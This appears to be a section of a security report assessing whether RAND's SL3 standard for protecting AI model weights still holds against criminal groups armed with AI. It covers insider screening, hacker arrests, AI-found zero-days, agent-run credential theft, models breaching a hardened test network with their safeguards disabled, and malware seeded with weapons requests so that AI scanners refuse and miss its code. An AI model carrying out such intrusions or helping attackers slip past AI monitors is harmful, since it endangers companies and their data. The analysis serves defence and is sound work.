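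The charge concerns intercepted conversations, not model weights. Whatever the court decides, the alleged methods show what SL3's controls on weights can and can't do. An output cap doesn't stop someone from recording a conversation with a microphone or photographing a screen, because neither sends anything through the company's network. A single photograph might be enough to steal a product plan, but if each one captures 5 KB of text, a thief would need 20 million to copy 100 GB of weights.

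SL3's monthly searches for unauthorised devices are more relevant, but they cover only the places where a company keeps its weights. With monthly searches, a hidden microphone would run for about two weeks on average before anyone found it. OpenAI found this one much sooner. A company that wants to protect its plans as well as its weights would have to search its meeting rooms too, and more often than once a month.

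### The cost to trust and openness

Researchers work faster when they can read one another's results and ask about one another's projects. Strict controls on people make this harder. A researcher who knows that the company reviews every unusual download may stop looking at other teams' work. Training employees to spot suspicious behavior can also make them wary of a colleague who works odd hours or is going through a divorce.

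Screening will mostly flag innocent people, because real insiders are rare. If two of a company's 1,000 employees are stealing data, and its screening flags 90% of thieves and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it will flag about 50 innocent people and probably both thieves. Only about 4% of the people flagged would be guilty, and the company would screen everyone again six months later. This is a good reason to reserve extensive screening for people with sensitive access, as RAND does. If only 100 employees have such access, the same error rate would flag about five innocent people each time.

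Judging employees by nationality, as the OpenAI case may tempt companies to do, would be unfair to many researchers. It would also be poor security against criminals, who can bribe or threaten anyone and can pretend to represent any country or cause. Foreign employees might also be less willing to report that someone had approached them, for fear that the company would suspect them.

Limiting access damages trust less than investigating employees' lives, because the limits apply to everyone and don't imply that anyone is a suspect. A researcher can discuss an experiment freely without being able to copy the model. Access limits don't work as well for ideas, since colleagues have to hear an idea to discuss it. A company that mainly wants to protect its weights can therefore keep most of its openness, but one that wants to keep its research secret has to give some up.

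### Arrests and their effect

Police have caught several people from these groups. A London court convicted two LAPSUS$ hackers in 2023, according to RAND. *Teenage TfL hackers sentenced to years in prison following Scattered Spider attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that two young men linked to Scattered Spider received prison sentences in July 2026 for hacking London's transport authority in 2024. Buchanan, arrested at a Spanish airport in June 2024, was sentenced to six years in prison in November 2026.

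That autumn, Dutch police arrested a 24-year-old on suspicion of helping ShinyHunters with thefts and extortion. Slashdot's *Dutch Police Arrest 'Reformed' Hacker In Shiny Hunters Investigation* (2026) reports that the suspect already had a conviction for cybercrime. Muncaster's *Net Closes Around ShinyHunters with Another FBI Arrest* (2026) reports that in October the FBI arrested a Canadian cybersecurity executive in the same investigation. Neither arrest proves guilt, but if the accusation against the executive is true, a career in security does not guarantee that a person can be trusted with access.

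The attacks continued after the earlier arrests. LAPSUS$ published samples of Mercor's data in 2026, more than two years after the London convictions, and the alliance emerged after American prosecutors had charged five alleged members of Scattered Spider. A group's name is weak evidence of who is behind an attack, though, because anyone can adopt a famous one. There might also have been more attacks without the arrests.

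Slow punishment probably weakens the deterrent. Buchanan was sentenced 29 months after his arrest, and a teenager who sees friends making money now may not worry about a trial years away. *ShinyHunters Defiant After FBI Calls on Members to Come Forward* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the group claimed to be unimpressed when the FBI made that call after arresting a suspected leader. The group said that its hack of the FBI had been a marketing campaign and that it had never meant to publish the stolen data.

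The FBI's appeal may disrupt these crews more than the arrests do. The crews already suffer from feuds and betrayals, and members who suspect one another of talking to the police have reason to stop sharing stolen logins. Investigators could measure the effect by comparing the number of break-ins that use the group's methods, whatever name the attackers give, in the six months before and after the autumn arrests. The later period ends in spring 2027.

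## Whether AI-assisted attacks have outrun the level-three defences

RAND's experts estimated in 2024 what a team of ten criminals could do. AI systems can now do part of that team's work, including searching software for flaws and running an intrusion. Some people think SL3 now faces stronger attackers than RAND designed it for, because criminals are starting to move as fast and find as many new flaws as only states once could. Others, including Britain's NCSC, think AI has made familiar attacks faster and cheaper but hasn't created new kinds, and that good security practice still stops nearly all of them.

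Each of RAND's scores estimated the chance that a single operation could carry out a method of attack against an average technology company with only SL1 protections. RAND warned that the feasibility of some methods "might change substantially over time", and that its assessments might be too low, partly because new tools make existing attacks easier.

RAND also gave separate scores to finding a single zero-day and having access to zero-days in bulk, and the experts disagreed widely about how feasible bulk access was. SL3's design allows for an attacker who has a zero-day, but an attacker who could find another whenever a company fixed the last one would be much harder to keep out.

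### What criminals have done with AI

In May 2026 Google described the first zero-day exploit that it believes criminals developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication on a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web browser. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), well-known criminal groups were planning to use the exploit together against many victims at once. Google's warning to the tool's maker may have prevented the attack.

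The flaw was an exception that the tool's developer had written into the login code, based on a mistaken assumption about what could be trusted. Conventional scanners look for crashes and mishandled input, so they tend to miss code that runs as written but rests on a bad assumption. Language models are better at comparing what a developer meant to enforce with what the exceptions allow.

Google has "high confidence" that AI helped the criminals both find the flaw and exploit it. It bases this on the style of the script, which had a textbook layout, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. The style is good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. The exploit worked only with a valid username and password, so the criminals had to steal or buy a login first.

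A case Google published in September shows AI speeding up a whole operation. An intruder suspected of having a financial motive broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of AI agents there, using a coding chatbot and prewritten instructions. The agents collected thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). They fixed their own errors and switched network addresses without an operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's addresses.

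Techzine reports that the credentials belonged to third parties. Even 2,000 credentials in six hours would be more than five a minute, faster than their owners could replace them by hand. But the count doesn't show how many gave access to anything valuable. A person had also made the first break-in and prepared the instructions, and Google said it had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against a real target.

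By the autumn, criminals no longer had to build such a system themselves. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that ARTEX, a free AI tool for penetration testing, came out in July and that attackers were misusing it within weeks. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October but kept spreading. A survey of the internet up to 24 November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

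On 5 December the FBI warned of "a broader shift" towards largely automated attacks. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure around the world. The tools automate attacks from the first scan to the removal of data, and quickly combine several minor configuration errors to gain administrator privileges.

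The FBI's warning gives more detail about methods than about scale. It listed 102 internet addresses linked to the activity but named no victims (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). ThreatRoundup adds that the FBI gave no count of incidents and that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. The American cybersecurity agency CISA has said only that it responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

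### Why the NCSC still recommends the basics

The best statement of the opposing view came from the NCSC on 24 November. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining free tools such as ARTEX with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. The tools searched exhaustively and cost little to run. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, gave attackers no ability that a typical criminal lacked, and were noisy enough for defenders to detect easily. The NCSC concluded that good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

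This is strong evidence about attacks that victims noticed and reported. Victims are less likely to notice a quiet attack and report it to the NCSC, and the agency warned that future tools may be stealthier.

The NCSC's conclusion is also less reassuring than it sounds, because companies make basic mistakes all the time and AI gives them less time to correct them. The agency warned that attackers can now take minutes to find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Suppose a company removes an exposed key after 30 days. If attackers take 1,000 days on average to find such a key, the chance that they find it before the company removes it is about 3%. If they take ten days on average, the chance is 95%. A company with ordinary habits can therefore become much less safe even if the NCSC is right that nothing is new.

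A week after this assessment, a British government test produced the best evidence for the other side. The AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models, had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April, the institute had reported the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The speed of the progress surprised the institute, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

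GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The 12 successes imply a true success rate on that network of at least 78%, with 95% confidence.

The test was easier than a real attack because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching. The lack of a security team matters most for SL3, because SL3 requires constant monitoring. If AI tools are as noisy as the NCSC found, an alert team might have ended many of these runs in the first hour. The result is good evidence that hardening alone can't protect a network for long, but it doesn't show that the models could defeat a company with SL3's alarms and staff.

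According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), AI models built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google also got into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Cathedral's agents reached Anthropic's business data in under 12 hours by going through suppliers' software.

After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC described a "major step change" in AI's ability to attack. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that the agency considers a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, although none of its advice is new. The advice is now more urgent, and KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency wants organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours.

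### SL3's deadlines and the PHP emergency

At SL3, RAND gives companies two days to install critical updates on personal devices and seven days on production systems. The longer deadline makes sense if the main danger is that a hasty update will break a service customers use, but a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the old code with the new, work out how to exploit the flaw and attack companies that haven't updated. AI can speed up each of these steps.

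The time between a flaw's discovery and its use in attacks is already a matter of days, and AI could cut it to hours by 2027, according to an NCSC forecast reported in City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK’s national infrastructure*. Some attacks already come close to that speed. Attackers tried to exploit LiteLLM's April flaw about 36 hours after news of it spread, before either of RAND's deadlines would have expired.

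An emergency in October 2026 tested the seven-day deadline on a large scale. It involved PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. On 21 October its developers released urgent fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before they were repaired. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

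SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports that attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers by 26 October. A company that updated its production servers on the last permitted day, 28 October, would have met RAND's deadline but still been open to a working attack for at least two days. The table shows how long a company that uses its full deadline stays exposed after attacks begin. The last row is hypothetical.

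| Attackers begin | Personal devices, two-day deadline | Production systems, seven-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the fix, as with the PHP decoys at the latest | Not exposed | 2 days |
| 36 hours after disclosure, as with LiteLLM | 12 hours | 5.5 days |
| Six hours after disclosure | 42 hours | 6.75 days |

Because of the leak, a company's exposure to the PHP flaws may have begun before 21 October, while there was still no patch to install. A patch deadline doesn't help during that period. The BBC and Wikimedia could only make their servers harder to reach, which would turn some readers away.

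The emergency also gives the NCSC's side some support. Five days after the fixes came out, nobody had reported mass exploitation, even though the flaws were critical, widely known and present on a huge number of sites. Quick updates and restricted access may have prevented mass exploitation. Attackers may also have broken in quietly and waited, which the decoys could not have detected.

Seven days is too long to wait before patching a server that anyone on the internet can contact. It may be acceptable for the machines that hold model weights, because a criminal has to get through other systems first. A company could therefore set its patching deadlines by how easily an attacker can reach a machine, with hours for public websites and login systems and longer for isolated machines. Installing every update within hours would also increase the danger from malware disguised as an urgent fix.

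### When flaws are plentiful

PHP was one of many programs that needed urgent repairs in 2026. By mid-November the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 software flaws recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025, and it attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

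If the share of flaws that were exploited held steady at 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws at least doubled. That share of 2025's total, which was below 50,000, would be fewer than 700 flaws, while 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400.

British officials nevertheless said in early November that they had not yet seen exploitation rise as much as discoveries (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both findings can be true, because VulnCheck counts flaws, while officials may be counting attacks. A gang that used to break into 20 companies through one flaw may now use two flaws to break into the same 20. VulnCheck's percentage may also grow as investigators discover older attacks.

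A company that relies on fixing every flaw before attackers exploit it has to succeed thousands of times a year. SL3 relies on this less than most standards do. RAND calls "aggressively reducing the attack surface" the level's key theme. The attack surface is everything an outsider can send data to or log in to. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd's argument that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability" and finding a particular bug is a detail. Code that handles the weights therefore has to offer only simple functions and use as little outside software as possible.

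The table compares three designs, using an assumed 1% or 3% chance per year that criminals will exploit a flaw in any given exposed component before the company fixes it. The 3% rate represents attackers with better AI.

| Design | Chance of a way in at 1% per component | At 3% per component |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, 100 exposed components | 63% | 95% |
| One layer, 10 exposed components | 10% | 26% |
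| Two independent layers, 10 components each | 0.9% | 7% |

At the higher rate, the company with 100 components is almost certain to have a way in, while the one with two small layers is still fairly safe. But the two-layer company's risk has grown more than sevenfold, because the attacker is now more likely to get through each layer and the two probabilities are multiplied together. Two layers give a company time to adapt to better attackers, but they don't make it permanently safe.

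The calculation also assumes that the layers are independent. AI tools may undermine that independence by searching every login and setting for a connection, such as an administrator's password that opens both layers or an old link between two networks. The FBI says these tools combine minor errors of this kind.

Some of SL3's protection for weights doesn't depend on how fast the attacker works. An intruder who breaks in within five hours still needs months or years to copy out a terabyte under a tight cap on outgoing data. Customer data and secrets have no such protection, so AI's speed makes extortion easier long before it makes weights easy to steal. However, SL3 lets software enforce the cap, so a criminal with a supply of new software flaws may target it.

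### What defenders gain

Criminals and companies use the same models to find software flaws. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April, soon found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, according to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*. Google uses AI agents to find flaws and repair them automatically. Richard Horne, who leads Britain's NCSC, said that the developers of the Linux operating system's core had fixed more than 1,000 flaws in one month.

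Defenders can also see their own source code and network plans, so they can search for flaws more thoroughly than an outsider, but they have trouble acting on the results. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a VulnCheck review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, or about 4%, while another 4,866 were with the software's maintainers. That percentage may understate progress, since recent reports take time to resolve and maintainers may not record every repair. Still, someone has to check each report, write a fix that breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it, and many maintainers are volunteers.

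The backlog is dangerous because a criminal's model may find the same flaw independently. Anyone who stole the unpublished reports would learn of thousands of flaws without searching for them. A company that collects such reports should therefore protect them about as carefully as its own secrets.

AI can help companies decide which software flaws to fix first. If a company's software contains 1,000 known flaws and attackers will exploit 1.4% of them, only 14 need urgent repair, but nobody knows in advance which ones. A system that picked out 100 flaws, including 13 of those 14, would cut the urgent work by nine-tenths and miss one. The FBI advises companies to start with weaknesses that lie on a path to critical systems, whatever their general severity rating. A model that can read the company's network plans could trace those paths.

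The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* also suggests using AI to detect and investigate attacks and to automate the response. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, warns that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can and that autonomous defence isn't mature enough to rely on. An attacker whose agent makes a mistake usually tries again, but a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a data centre may cost the company millions.

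The FBI's advice is compatible with this caution. The bureau wants companies to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, and have staff review the action afterwards. Staff can undo these simple steps within minutes, and fixed rules can trigger them without AI. They would have been valuable against the six-hour campaign, which could have started and finished overnight. But some alarms will be false. If a company checks 50,000 logins a day and wrongly blocks one in 10,000, five employees a day will need help getting back in, and criminals may phone the help desk pretending to be one of them.

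Attackers have begun to target AI defences. SiliconANGLE reports that some of TeamPCP's malware contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons, probably so that an AI security scanner would refuse to read the file and miss the malicious code below. A company can counter this by treating every refusal as an alarm and sending the file to a different scanner.

More secure code would need fewer repairs. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked research on using AI to write such code fifth in importance among AI security tasks. They also warned that AI-generated code can spread vulnerable software more quickly, so the benefit depends on developers checking the generated code.

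### Whether OC3 still describes criminal groups

RAND defines OC3 by people, time, money and starting access, and AI changes what an attacker can do with each. At $50 a run, OC3's $1 million budget would pay for 20,000 attempts like GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest, and an OC1 amateur's $1,000 would pay for 20. Real attacks would cost more, and a criminal would also need an equally capable model without working safeguards. But if openly available models reach that level, one person with a few days and little skill could attempt what RAND expected of professionals.

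In its forecast for the years to 2027, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI tools would give more states and criminals the ability to break into systems. But an AI agent can't give a gang everything that distinguishes RAND's OC4, such as legal protection from a government, an intelligence service's infrastructure or an employee who has worked at the target for years. On current evidence, AI is moving criminals towards OC4 in speed and in finding flaws, but much less in other respects.

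Gangs are also increasingly interested in AI models. Google's September report described several extortion cases in which thieves took technology, media and healthcare companies' own models, along with source code and prompts. One group threatened to publish a healthcare company's model and drug research unless it paid. These cases show that some extortionists already consider models worth stealing, although the stolen models did not belong to leading developers.

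Much of the dispute arises because SL3 means both a goal, thwarting OC3 attackers, and a list of measures that RAND's experts thought sufficient in 2024. If criminals become more capable, the goal stays the same but the list has to grow, because a company that has adopted every measure on the 2024 list can no longer be sure that it meets the goal. RAND wrote that its benchmarks would probably need corrections over time.

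Experts could start by re-scoring the eight attack methods that RAND left to SL4, assuming an attacker with current AI tools. Two SL4 measures also look useful against fast attackers. Hardware limits on output don't depend on software that a criminal might exploit, and a 24-hour wait before sensitive changes gives people time to notice an attack that would otherwise be over within hours.

### Measuring the balance

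Counts of flaws or AI-assisted attacks are weak evidence of who is winning, since both can rise while companies become safer. Comparing attackers with defenders is more useful.

| Measurement | Attackers are gaining if | Defenders are gaining if |
|---|---|---|
| Time from disclosure to first attack, against time to install the fix | Attacks speed up more than updates | Updates speed up more than attacks |
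| Flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists | The number grows | The number shrinks, even as discoveries increase |
| Time from break-in to theft, against time to containment | Theft usually comes first | Containment usually comes first |
| AI-found flaws awaiting repair | The backlog grows | Maintainers fix more than they receive |
| Break-ins at companies that followed good practice | Their share of incidents rises | Their share stays close to zero |

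The last measurement would test the NCSC's position most directly. The agency could publish, for each batch of incidents it handles, how many victims lacked a basic precaution and which one. If the share of well-defended victims rose from 2% to 20%, good practice would no longer be enough. Averaging the times in the first row can hide the fastest attacks. A company that installs fixes in two days looks safe if attackers take ten days on average, but it is still exposed if they exploit a tenth of the flaws within hours.

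The AI Security Institute could also repeat the Zero Energy test with a security team on duty and a large dummy file of weights behind two independent layers and an output cap. If the defenders stopped all 12 runs, the model's true success rate against that defence would be below about 22%, with 95% confidence. If the model got into the network but never removed a useful part of the file, SL3 would have worked as RAND designed it to.
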